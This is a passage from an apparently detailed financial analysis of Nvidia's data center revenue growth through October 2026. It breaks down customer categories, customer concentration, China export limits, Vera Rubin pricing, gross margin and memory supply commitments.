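Anthropic gets Nvidia capacity through cloud providers, so it could fall under either of the first two cases. If it rents more capacity, Hyperscale revenue rises if the provider is Google Cloud, and ACIE revenue rises if the provider is a neocloud (a newer company that mainly rents out AI computing).

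Nebius, a neocloud, agreed in September 2025 to supply computing capacity to Microsoft. The racks that Nebius buys for that contract would probably count as ACIE, although the demand comes from Microsoft. Some of ACIE's growth therefore comes from the same large companies that make up Hyperscale.

Colette Kress attributed ACIE's growth in the July 2026 quarter to demand from "AI natives, enterprises, and sovereign customers", in remarks quoted by the investor and blogger Tunguz. AI natives are companies built around AI, and sovereign customers are governments and the national projects they back.

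Nvidia doesn't publish how much each of these groups spends, but carmaking gives some idea of the industrial share. Nvidia earned $8 billion over 12 months from systems on carmakers' premises. Even this large industry accounted for only about 7% of ACIE revenue, which was $108.7 billion over the year to July 2026.

### One customer that changed category

In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia moved one unnamed customer from ACIE to Hyperscale because the customer's business model had changed, and it revised the figures for earlier quarters to match. The difference between Nvidia's May table of quarterly revenue by category and the revised table it published in August shows roughly how much that customer had been buying.

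| Quarter to ($ billion) | Hyperscale, May table | Hyperscale, August table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 0.3 |
| October 2025 | 30.3 | 35.1 | 4.8 |
| January 2026 | 33.8 | 42.2 | 8.4 |
| April 2026 | 37.9 | 43.1 | 5.2 |

The subtraction assumes that Nvidia changed nothing else, and Nvidia mentions only this company in its note on the revision. This implies that a single customer's purchases rose from $0.3 billion in one quarter to $8.4 billion two quarters later, or 12% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter.

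Moving that customer greatly changed the growth rates. In the May table, Hyperscale revenue grew 12% in the April 2026 quarter from the quarter before, and ACIE revenue grew 31%. In the August table, Hyperscale grew 2% and ACIE grew 60% in the same quarter, although Nvidia's sales were identical in both versions. Growth in either category can therefore depend on how Nvidia classifies one or two very large buyers.

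### How ACIE produced over half of the growth

At the published growth rate of 195%, ACIE revenue of $47.5 billion is 2.95 times the year-earlier figure, so ACIE revenue in the October 2025 quarter was $16.1 billion. Data Center revenue in that quarter was $51.2 billion, which leaves $35.1 billion for Hyperscale. Nvidia's August table has the same figures for ACIE and Hyperscale.

That match is a useful check on the October 2026 split because secwatch.observer generates its summaries of company filings automatically. The two parts also add up to the $107.6 billion of Data Center revenue in Nvidia's release.

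| $ billion | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 | Increase | Growth | Share of Nvidia's total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 35.1 | 60.1 | 25.0 | 71% | 42% |
| ACIE | 16.1 | 47.5 | 31.4 | 195% | 53% |

Nvidia's total revenue rose by $58.8 billion over the year, and ACIE accounted for $31.4 billion of the increase. If ACIE revenue had stayed at $16.1 billion, Nvidia's revenue would have grown 48% instead of doubling.

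ACIE did not lead in every quarter, though.

| Quarter to | Hyperscale ($ billion) | Sequential growth | ACIE ($ billion) | Sequential growth | ACIE's share of Data Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 45% | 16.1 | −5% | 31% |
| January 2026 | 42.2 | 20% | 20.1 | 25% | 32% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 2% | 32.2 | 60% | 43% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 13% | 40.3 | 25% | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 23% | 47.5 | 18% | 44% |

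Most of the shift toward ACIE happened in the April quarter. By October 2026 Hyperscale was growing faster again, adding $11.4 billion in three months while ACIE added $7.2 billion.

ACIE's 195% growth is also measured from a weak quarter. Its revenue had barely risen in the previous year, from $15.1 billion in October 2024 to $16.1 billion in October 2025, while Hyperscale revenue more than doubled. ACIE's recent growth therefore looks partly like catching up, though over the two years its revenue grew 3.1-fold and Hyperscale revenue 3.8-fold.

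Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from…*, reported that Kress said after the July results that about half of the data center business came from outside the largest cloud companies. ACIE's share that quarter was 45%, so "about half" was generous. It would have been accurate for the April quarter, when ACIE's share was 49.7% under the old classification.

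The split is also an imperfect guide to demand. As long as Nvidia is short of supply, the split depends partly on whose orders Nvidia fills first and whose buildings have power ready.

The largest cloud companies can pay for much of their equipment out of profits from established businesses, while many neoclouds depend on borrowing. Nvidia has guaranteed some of the neoclouds' data center leases. A larger ACIE share probably makes Nvidia's revenue depend more on lenders' continued willingness to finance newer companies.

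### Direct customers and end customers

Nvidia often sells to one company while another ends up with the machines. In its quarterly report for the period to July 2026, Nvidia calls the companies that buy from it "direct customers". They include distributors, server makers, cloud companies and AI developers. Companies that buy Nvidia's products through a direct customer are "indirect customers", or "end customers".

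Nvidia lists cloud companies and AI developers as both direct and indirect customers. It lists AI clouds, ordinary businesses and public bodies only as indirect customers. The lists are examples and may be incomplete, but they suggest that much of ACIE's revenue reaches Nvidia through server makers.

A system assembler can be one of Nvidia's largest direct customers without using any of the chips itself. Suppose a cloud company orders 1,000 racks from an assembler. The assembler, as Nvidia's direct customer, buys the processors and switches, adds parts such as power supplies and cooling, tests the racks and bills the cloud company.

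US accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Nvidia gives each such customer's share of revenue in its quarterly reports (10-Qs). The October 2026 report is delayed, so the July report has the latest full set of figures.

| Period | Direct customers with at least 10% of revenue |
|---|---|
| Quarter to July 2025 | 23%, 16% |
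| Quarter to July 2026 | 16% |
| Six months to July 2025 | 20%, 15% |
| Six months to July 2026 | 16%, 15%, 13% |

In the six months to July 2026, three direct customers provided 44% of Nvidia's revenue, or about $78 billion. In the same period a year earlier, two provided 35%. The largest customer's share fell from 20% to 16%.

Individual customers' purchases changed a lot between quarters. Only one direct customer accounted for at least 10% of revenue in the July 2026 quarter, although three did over the six months ending that July. At least two of those three must have bought less than $9.6 billion each in the July quarter, down from more than $12 billion each in the April quarter.

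Such a drop can occur without a fall in demand if the chips are sold through different direct customers. Nvidia also divides its revenue by the location of direct customers' headquarters, and those figures suggest that this happened.

| Headquarters of direct customer ($ billion) | Quarter to April 2025 | Quarter to July 2025 | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.7 | 32.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 |
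| Taiwan | 7.6 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 9.7 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Other | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Revenue from American direct customers fell by $3.7 billion between the April and July quarters of 2026, while revenue from Taiwanese ones rose by $15.0 billion. Hyperscale revenue grew 13% over the same three months, so the big American cloud companies were not cutting back. More of the equipment was probably passing through Taiwanese manufacturers before reaching them and other buyers.

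Most of the data center equipment that Taiwanese companies buy from Nvidia goes to end customers elsewhere. In *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimated that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its Data Center revenue from Taiwanese customers.

These indirect purchases make the concentration figures hard to interpret. For example, suppose two cloud companies each account for 20% of Nvidia's sales. If both buy everything through the same assembler, Nvidia reports one direct customer with 40% of sales. If each divides its orders equally among the same five assemblers, every assembler has 8% and Nvidia reports no large customer. Nvidia depends on the two cloud companies to the same extent in both cases.

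Direct customers matter more for collecting payment. At the end of July 2026, five of them owed Nvidia about $44 billion, or 70% of all the money its customers owed. If an assembler failed or paid late, Nvidia would wait for its money even if demand from cloud companies was unchanged.

### Comparing Nvidia's sales with the clouds' spending

The largest cloud companies publish their capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and the chips in them. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by that spending is an unreliable way to estimate Nvidia's share of the AI build-out, as the quarter at the start of the doubling shows.

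For July to September 2025, Microsoft reported capital expenditure of $34.9 billion, Amazon $34.2 billion, Alphabet $24.0 billion and Meta $19.4 billion, a total of $112.5 billion. Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue in the quarter to October 2025 equalled 31% of that.

The total depends on what each company includes. Microsoft counts assets it acquires through finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Its cash payments for property and equipment were only $19.4 billion that quarter. Using that figure instead would raise Nvidia's apparent share from 31% to 36% with no change in chip purchases.

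The two figures being divided also cover different companies. Hyperscale includes public clouds beyond these four, such as Oracle's. When a large cloud rents machines from a neocloud, the neocloud buys the equipment, and the sale probably counts as ACIE. Removing Oracle from one figure and adding the rented machines to the other would require data that Nvidia doesn't publish.

Nvidia's revenue and cloud companies' reported spending also differ in amount and timing. If an assembler buys $3.0 million of Nvidia parts in September and sells the finished rack to a cloud company for $3.4 million in November, Nvidia records $3.0 million in its October quarter. The cloud company records $3.4 million in its December quarter, which includes other suppliers' parts and the assembler's profit. Even without an assembler, the periods differ, because Nvidia's quarter ends almost a month after the cloud companies'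 September quarter.

Much of the cloud companies' spending also goes to things other than Nvidia's products, including land, buildings, power equipment and, at Google and Amazon, AI chips of their own design. Amazon's figure includes warehouses as well. Nvidia's share of the spending could fall simply because a cloud company had started constructing buildings that it would later fill with Nvidia's racks.

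Comparing growth rates avoids some of these problems, as long as the definitions stay the same. Growth in the four companies' spending is best compared with Hyperscale's 71%, because Nvidia's overall 103% includes the much faster growth in ACIE. A gap that lasted for years would be better evidence that Nvidia was gaining or losing share of these companies' budgets than a gap over one or two quarters, which could come from the timing of deliveries.

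### China and the export rules

Nvidia's sales of AI processors for data centers in China had almost stopped before the doubling began. The US government restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

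Revenue from direct customers headquartered in China fell from $9.7 billion in the April 2025 quarter to $4.0 billion in the July quarter, or from 22% of Nvidia's revenue to 9%. The government later granted some licences, but they led to few sales. Game Industry Library (2025), summarizing Nvidia's report for the October 2025 quarter, put H20 sales under those licences at about $50 million, less than 0.1% of the quarter's revenue.

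In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger chip from the Hopper generation, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the sales. Nvidia nevertheless assumed no Data Center computing revenue from China in its May and November 2026 guidance.

To sell in China, Nvidia needs both an American licence and Chinese customers who are willing and free to buy. When Nvidia reported its October 2025 results, it said large orders for the H20 had not materialized and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nvidia has good reason to leave China out of its guidance, because so much about these sales is outside its control.

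The assumption covers only processors and computing systems for data centers, so Nvidia can still expect revenue from networking equipment or gaming chips sold in China. This helps explain why direct customers with headquarters in China bought $7.9 billion of products in the July 2026 quarter, almost twice as much as a year earlier.

At least $0.7 billion of the purchases must have been Data Center products, because Edge Computing, which includes gaming chips, earned only $7.2 billion worldwide that quarter. The real amount was probably much higher, since Edge Computing has many customers elsewhere.

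That doesn't show that Nvidia sold restricted chips into China, because a company headquartered there may buy equipment for customers in other countries, as Taiwanese manufacturers do. Lenovo, for example, is headquartered in Hong Kong and sells servers worldwide. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may differ from the headquarters location.

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips that a foreign company has bought. Under the export rules in force in 2025, selling advanced chips to a company headquartered in China required a licence even if the chips went to another country, but renting that company time on chips in a foreign data center was generally legal.

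*The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing capacity, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia equipment. It also reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade US export rules. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diverted chips.

If the chips stayed in the foreign data centers where Megaspeed said they were, Chinese customers could have rented them within the rules at the time. Moving them to China without a licence would have been an illegal export.

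Investigators can't tell from Nvidia's revenue figures which of these happened. Nvidia would list a direct sale to a Singapore company under "Other", and a sale through a Taiwanese server maker under Taiwan. Either sale would probably count as ACIE revenue. To find out where the chips went, investigators need shipping records, serial numbers and inspections of the data centers.

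## More hardware or higher prices

Most of the increase in Nvidia's revenue seems to have come from selling more hardware, rather than from charging higher prices or selling more expensive combinations of equipment. Nvidia doesn't publish enough information to separate these causes exactly.

### Units, price and mix

Revenue is the number of units sold multiplied by their average price:

revenue = units × average price

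For example, a company that sells 100 GPUs at $40,000 each earns $4 million. It could double that in any of these ways:

| | GPUs sold | Price of a GPU | Other equipment sold | Revenue | Revenue per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | $40,000 | – | $4 million | $40,000 |
| More units | 200 | $40,000 | – | $8 million | $40,000 |
| Higher price | 100 | $80,000 | – | $8 million | $80,000 |
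| Richer mix | 100 | $40,000 | $4 million | $8 million | $80,000 |

"Mix" means the combination of products a company sells. With the richer mix, a GPU still costs $40,000, but customers also buy central processors, switches and cables to go with it. Revenue per GPU doubles, just as it would after a price rise, so that figure alone doesn't show which one happened.

The causes can also combine. If Nvidia sold 45% more GPUs and earned 40% more from each, its revenue would multiply by 1.45 × 1.40 = 2.03, which matches its growth.

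The biggest recent change in Nvidia's product mix, from separate components to complete systems, started before the doubling. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA AI infrastructure buildout accelerates* described the change when Nvidia reported its October 2025 results. Networking revenue has since grown faster than computing revenue. If it had grown at the same rate as computing, Data Center revenue in the July 2026 quarter would have been only $3.9 billion lower, a difference equal to about a tenth of Data Center's growth in the nine months from October 2025.

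### What a Vera Rubin rack contains

The Vera Rubin NVL72 has as many main processors as the rack it replaces, the Grace Blackwell NVL72, but nearly every part is new.

| Part | Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 Blackwell | 72 Rubin |
| Central processors | 36 Grace, with 72 cores each | 36 Vera, with 88 cores each |
| High-bandwidth memory | HBM3E | HBM4, a faster generation |
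| NVLink speed per GPU | 1.8 terabytes a second | 3.6 terabytes a second |

A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions. Nvidia designed Vera's cores itself, whereas Grace uses cores designed by the British company Arm. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips packaged beside the GPU. The new rack also has BlueField-4 processors, which handle network traffic, storage and security so that the main processors don't have to.

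Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* that Vera Rubin systems could produce ten times as many tokens as Grace Blackwell systems with the same electrical power. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models read and write. The comparison presumably comes from Nvidia and uses tasks that suit the new rack, so the gain on other tasks may be much smaller.

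With such gains, whether prices have risen depends on what counts as a unit. If a new rack costs 50% more than the old one but does three times as much work, a given amount of computing costs half as much as before.

Even the number of GPUs depends on how Nvidia counts them. Each Blackwell or Rubin GPU contains two large pieces of silicon. In 2025 Nvidia counted each piece as a GPU and planned to call the Vera Rubin rack the NVL144. It later went back to counting each pair as one GPU, and the same rack became the NVL72.

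### How quickly Vera Rubin sales grew

The first Vera Rubin systems were switching on by July 2026, but Nvidia recorded no revenue from Rubin chips in the quarter ending that month, according to the research group Epoch AI. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion the next quarter, about 17% of Nvidia's total revenue and 19% of its Data Center revenue.

Five cloud companies were running the racks by November, and two of them, Oracle and Google Cloud, had made Vera Rubin systems generally available, so customers no longer needed early access. The release reprinted by TechPowerUp lists SpaceXSI as the next company to bring racks online.

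Vera Rubin's ramp was Nvidia's fastest in dollars, as the company claims, but it was slower than Blackwell's relative to the size of the business. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first quarter of volume sales, which ended in January 2025. Nvidia was much smaller then, and that was 31% of its Data Center revenue.

Customers seem to be putting the new racks to work sooner. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. This shortens the delay between Nvidia's revenue and working AI capacity. If Nvidia delivers racks evenly through a quarter, about two-thirds of them are still idle at the end of it with a two-month delay, compared with about a third with a one-month delay.

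### What a system costs, and how many Nvidia sold

Blackwood points out that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for Vera Rubin. The most useful published figures are older and mostly cover Blackwell.

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Rubin revenue, 2025 and 2026 combined | $500 billion | Nvidia's forecast, October 2025 |
| Blackwell and Rubin GPUs over the same period | 20 million, counting two per package | Nvidia's forecast, October 2025 |
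| Price of a Grace Blackwell NVL72 | About $3 million | Analysts at the bank HSBC, 2024 |
| Vera Rubin revenue, quarter to October 2026 | Nearly $20 billion | Nvidia |
| Vera Rubin racks shipped, and their price | – | Not published |

Nvidia's two forecasts imply revenue of $25,000 per GPU, or $50,000 for each package of two. A rack has 72 packages, so that is about $3.6 million per rack. This figure is fairly close to HSBC's estimate, although it is an average across two generations and counts revenue from networking and other equipment as GPU revenue.

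The estimated number of Vera Rubin racks depends on the assumed price. At $4 million per rack, $20 billion would pay for 5,000 racks containing 360,000 GPUs. At $6 million, it would pay for about 3,300 racks containing 240,000 GPUs. The real number could be lower at either price because Nvidia also sells Vera processors separately and may include them in its Vera Rubin revenue.

The price a cloud company pays for a rack can also include an assembler's parts and profit, so dividing Nvidia's revenue by that price would undercount the racks.

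Another measure of volume is the electrical power of the data centers that Nvidia equips. On the November 2025 call, Jensen Huang estimated that Nvidia earned $20 billion to $25 billion per gigawatt with Hopper and about $30 billion with Grace Blackwell. He expected Rubin to bring in more but gave no figure.

These estimates suggest that the new generation's higher price explains little of the doubling. If Vera Rubin earns Nvidia $40 billion per gigawatt, a third more than Grace Blackwell, the $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales would equip half a gigawatt. The same capacity would have earned Nvidia $15 billion with Grace Blackwell, so the higher price would account for only $5 billion of the $56.4 billion rise in Data Center revenue.

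### Whether Nvidia raised its prices

Most of the doubling therefore came from Blackwell and Nvidia's other existing data center products. Excluding Vera Rubin, Data Center revenue rose 71%, from $51.2 billion to $87.6 billion. If their prices stayed the same, nearly all of that increase came from selling more of these products.

Nvidia probably could have charged more. On the November 2026 call, Colette Kress said the price of renting a B300, a later and faster Blackwell GPU, had risen more than 60% since its launch (Eastmoney's Chinese translation, *英伟达财报电话会*, 2026). Some customers were renewing contracts for older Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price. Cloud companies collect those rents, so the increases don't add directly to Nvidia's revenue, but they show how much customers value the chips.

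According to Eastmoney, Nvidia says it charges all customers the same prices. When supplies are short, it gives priority to customers whose buildings and funding are ready, not to those who offer the most. But a uniform price can rise over time, and Nvidia doesn't publish its prices.

Gross margin can be used to estimate roughly how much Nvidia raised its prices. If the cost of making each product had stayed the same, a 20% price increase would have raised the margin from 73.4% to about 78%. With the same costs, the actual margin of 74.8% would fit a price increase of only 5% or 6%. But some component costs rose, especially for memory, so Nvidia could have raised its prices by more without a large change in margin.

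The shift to newer Blackwell products also complicates the comparison. By January 2026 the B300 accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the older H100 for less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If a B300 costs more than an earlier Blackwell GPU, a shift in sales towards the B300 raises Nvidia's average price even if neither GPU's price changes.

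Prices may matter more in 2027. Shilov reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year starting in February. On the call, Kress expressed confidence in Nvidia's prices but did not rule out changing them as competition develops.

### Computing power sold compared with revenue

Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI measures the computing power companies sell as well as the number of chips. Its database covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch converts their chips into "H100 equivalents", so a chip with twice the performance of Nvidia's H100 counts as two.

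In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new and ChatGPT had set off a surge in demand. If Nvidia's own sales of computing power also grew 2.5-fold a year, its revenue grew more slowly and the price of a unit of computing fell:

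change in price per unit = growth in revenue ÷ growth in computing power

| Nvidia revenue | Growth in revenue, per year | Growth in computing power, per year | Implied change in price per unit, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, year to October 2026 | 2.03-fold | 2.5-fold | −19% |
| Data Center, year to October 2026 | 2.10-fold | 2.5-fold | −16% |
| Data Center, year to July 2026 | 2.17-fold | 2.5-fold | −13% |
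| Data Center, October 2024 to July 2026 | 1.83-fold | 2.5-fold | −27% |

Data Center revenue matches Epoch's data better than total revenue does, and so do the calculations ending in July, because Epoch's data stop in mid-2026. The longest comparison is probably the most reliable, because Epoch's 2.5-fold rate is an average over several years, not the latest year's rate. That comparison starts from Data Center revenue of about $30.8 billion in October 2024, calculated from the 66% growth rate in Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*.

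Epoch sees some evidence that growth in computing power has slowed below that average, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before the next generation of chips. If computing power had only doubled in the year to July 2026, the price per unit would have risen about 8% instead of falling 13%.

Epoch's growth rate also covers every maker, while the revenue is Nvidia's alone. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's earlier findings, puts Nvidia's share of total AI computing power at over 60%, with Google and Amazon accounting for most of the rest. The implied price depends heavily on whether Nvidia kept its share of new sales. The table below assumes Nvidia started the year to July 2026 with 60%.

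| Nvidia's share of new computing power a year later | Growth in computing power sold by Nvidia | Implied change in Nvidia's price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1-fold | +4% |
| 60% | 2.5-fold | −13% |
| 70% | 2.9-fold | −26% |

Epoch's estimates are not a fully independent check on prices, either. Exact sales figures are often unavailable, so Epoch relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates. If an analyst assumes a price of $40,000, revenue of $40 billion implies 1 million chips. If the true price were $50,000, there would be only 800,000 chips, and the estimate of computing power would be 25% too high. The performance of each chip is less uncertain, because manufacturers publish specifications.

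Vera Rubin could widen the gap between growth in revenue and growth in computing power sold. If it provided twice as much computing per dollar as Blackwell, the $20 billion of Vera Rubin sales in the October 2026 quarter would represent as much computing power as $40 billion of Blackwell sales. Data Center sales would then be equivalent to $127.6 billion, or 2.5 times the October 2025 figure, while actual revenue was 2.1 times as high. The calculation assumes that Blackwell's price per unit of computing didn't change.

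### Revenue as a measure of AI capacity

Nvidia's revenue is a reasonable guide to the direction of the AI build-out, but it probably understates how fast computing power is growing, and the error compounds over time. At the growth rates since October 2024, Data Center revenue would multiply by about 3.4 in two years, and the computing power sold by about 6.3.

Revenue also measures additions to computing power, not the total in use. The Decoder put worldwide capacity in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, requiring over 10 gigawatts of power. Even if Nvidia's revenue stopped growing, the company's sales would still add to that total every quarter. Epoch's earlier estimate that total capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year therefore describes something different from its figure of 2.5-fold growth in quarterly additions. The earlier estimate also covers the years since 2022,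 including the surge in 2023.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of how much AI people can use. Kress said in November that token prices had fallen almost 60% since May, even as GPU rents rose. AI companies can charge less per token while paying more for each chip if better software and more efficient models let each chip produce more tokens per hour, or if they accept lower profits. To the extent that efficiency explains the lower prices, the supply of AI services has grown faster than both Nvidia's revenue and the computing power it sells.

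## Gross margin and the cost of memory

Nvidia's gross margin hardly moved while its revenue doubled. It was 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025 and 74.8% a year later. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, and the rising price of memory is probably the main reason.

### What goes into the cost of revenue

Nvidia's direct costs begin with wafers, the thin disks of silicon on which TSMC makes dozens of large chips at a time. TSMC generally charges by the wafer, so the cost of each working chip depends on how many chips on the wafer work. For example, if a $20,000 wafer has room for 60 chips, each working chip costs $333 if all 60 work and $500 if only 40 do.

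In the next step, packaging, TSMC and other firms mount the GPU's silicon and its high-bandwidth memory side by side on a shared base, a method TSMC calls CoWoS. They then attach the base to a substrate, a small layered board that connects the package to the rest of the computer. A fault at this stage is expensive because it can ruin both good silicon and good memory.

Besides the specialized memory stacked beside each GPU, Nvidia buys memory for its central processors, of a type also used in phones and laptops. The Vera Rubin rack's design allows up to 1.5 terabytes of this ordinary memory for each of its 36 Vera processors, about three times as much as Grace had. The new rack therefore makes Nvidia more exposed to the price of ordinary memory as well as the specialized kind.

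Contract manufacturers then assemble and test the boards and racks. Nvidia also includes two estimates in its cost of revenue. It records the expected cost of warranty repairs when it sells a system, and it records a loss, called a write-down, as soon as it no longer expects to recover what it paid for some of its inventory.

Nvidia counts the cost of most components as inventory until it sells the finished product, so that cost affects its gross margin only after a delay. At the end of July 2026 Nvidia held about 119 days of inventory, which means a rise in memory prices could take roughly four months to affect the margin fully.

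### Gross margin since early 2024

| Quarter to | GAAP gross margin |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 76.0% |
| April 2024 | 78.4% |
| July 2024 | 75.1% |
| October 2024 | 74.6% |
| January 2025 | 73.0% |
| April 2025 | 60.5% |
| July 2025 | 72.4% |
| October 2025 | 73.4% |
| January 2026 | About 75% (estimated) |
| April 2026 | About 75% (estimated) |
| July 2026 | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | 74.8% |
| January 2027 | 71% to 72% (guidance) |

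The two estimates add operating expenses back to operating income, assuming that expenses rose evenly from $5.8 billion in October 2025 to $8.4 billion in July 2026.

The margin peaked in April 2024, when Nvidia was selling a mature product, Hopper, into a severe shortage. It then fell as the company prepared Blackwell. In the July 2024 quarter, Nvidia wrote down Blackwell material because too few of the chips worked. The complete racks that followed contained more parts bought from other companies than the older boards. The margin later recovered to about 75% but never returned to its peak.

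### How the H20 charge worked

Gross margin fell sharply to 60.5% in April 2025, mostly because of the H20, the weaker GPU that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia had stocked up on H20 chips and parts for sales it expected to make there. While they were in inventory, they did not affect profit.

Once exporting the chip required a license, Nvidia no longer expected to sell most of its H20 stock. US accounting rules don't let a company value inventory above what it expects to get for it, so Nvidia reduced the stock's value and added the reduction to its cost of revenue. It also still owed suppliers for H20 parts it had promised to buy but had no use for, so it recorded that loss too. These losses made up the $4.5 billion charge.

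| Quarter to April 2025 ($ billion) | As reported | Without the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Cost of revenue | 17.4 | 12.9 |
| Gross profit | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| Gross margin | 60.5% | 70.7% |

The reported figures come from subtracting the July and October quarters from the nine-month totals in Nvidia's 10-Q for October 2025. Without the charge, the margin would still have been more than two percentage points below January's. Blackwell was in its second quarter of volume sales, and its early costs were probably still high.

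A write-down can raise the margin later, because when Nvidia sells a chip it has already written down to zero, the whole price is gross profit. This effect can't explain the recovery by October 2025. The roughly $50 million of H20 sales in that quarter would have added about 0.02 percentage points to the margin even if the chips had cost Nvidia nothing.

### What a steady margin means when revenue doubles

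If gross margin stays the same, gross profit and cost of revenue grow at the same rate as revenue. At October 2025's margin of 73.4%, revenue of $115.8 billion would have produced gross profit of $85.0 billion and cost of revenue of $30.8 billion, each 2.03 times the year-earlier figure.

Nvidia's gross profit rose by about $45 billion over the year. Sales growth at the old margin would have added $43 billion, and the higher margin added the other $2 billion or so.

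Nvidia's cost of revenue also nearly doubled, so part of the boom in AI spending went to the companies that make its chips, memory and racks. The steady gross margin shows that Nvidia's selling prices and product mix kept up with those companies' prices until October 2026.

### The forecast fall to between 71% and 72%

Nvidia had expected higher costs for at least a year. On the November 2025 earnings call, Colette Kress said that input costs were rising and that the company was working to keep gross margins "in the mid-seventies." Margins stayed in that range for the next four quarters.

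In August 2026 Nvidia disclosed a very large increase in its orders for memory. In November it forecast a gross margin of 71% to 72%, below the mid-seventies, on revenue of $130 billion in a quarter with an extra week. Eastmoney's report of the November call describes the pressure on the margin as temporary.

The lower margin makes a large difference to what Nvidia earns from growth. At the midpoints of its guidance:

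gross profit = $130.0 billion × 71.5% = $93.0 billion

increase in gross profit = $93.0 billion − $86.7 billion = $6.3 billion

increase in revenue = $130.0 billion − $115.8 billion = $14.2 billion

margin on the extra revenue = $6.3 billion ÷ $14.2 billion = 44%

The result depends on where in the range Nvidia lands.

| Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin | Gross profit ($ billion) | Margin on the extra revenue |
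|---|---|---|---|
| 126.1 | 71.5% | 90.2 | 34% |
| 130.0 | 71.0% | 92.3 | 40% |
| 130.0 | 71.5% | 93.0 | 44% |
| 130.0 | 72.0% | 93.6 | 49% |
| 133.9 | 71.5% | 95.7 | 50% |

Higher component costs affect most of what Nvidia ships, so the 44% figure doesn't mean that it will sell some racks at that margin and others at 75%. At October's margin, $130 billion of revenue would have brought in $97.2 billion of gross profit, so the lower margin costs Nvidia about $4.3 billion over the quarter.

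Direct costs would rise from 25.2 cents per dollar of revenue to 28.5 cents, an increase of 13%. The rise in memory prices needed to cause this depends on memory's share of Nvidia's direct costs. If memory makes up 30% of them, its cost per dollar of revenue would have to rise by 44%. If it makes up half, a 26% rise would be enough. Increases of that size are plausible in a severe shortage, so memory could explain the whole decline in gross margin even if the new product had no effect.

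Nvidia's margin can also fall without reducing its profit on each rack. Suppose a rack sells for $4.0 million and costs Nvidia $1.0 million, a margin of 75%. If memory adds $0.2 million to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, it still earns $3.0 million, but the margin falls to 71.4%. To keep the margin at 75%, Nvidia would have to raise the price by $0.8 million, four times the increase in cost.

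The forecast leaves less room for growth than that example might suggest. The forecast period includes an extra week, so gross profit per week would be almost unchanged, at a little over $6.6 billion. If Nvidia passes on all of its extra costs, it is forecasting roughly the same number of racks per week. It may instead plan to ship more racks and expect to earn less on each, which is more plausible given that it regularly beats its revenue guidance.

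### The growth of supply commitments

Nvidia responded to the shortage by promising to buy far more from its suppliers, much of it years ahead.

| End of | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Change from the previous quarter ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50 | – |
| January 2026 | 95 | +45 |
| April 2026 | 119 | +24 |
| July 2026 | 279 | +160 |
| October 2026 | 390 | +111 |

Another figure for April, $145 billion, probably includes goods in stock as well as those on order. It exceeds the figure in the table by $26 billion, which is about what Nvidia would have held in inventory at the time.

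Memory accounted for the jump in supply commitments in the July quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that Nvidia committed to buying up to $160 billion of memory that quarter, including through an agreement with SK Hynix. That matches the whole increase in the table and equals 57% of the $279 billion July total. The Korean news report *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026) also attributes that total mainly to long-term contracts with memory makers, naming Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

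Memory's share in October is less certain. If Nvidia still had the full $160 billion outstanding, the share would have fallen to 41% if none of the next $111 billion was for memory, or risen to 69% if all of it was.

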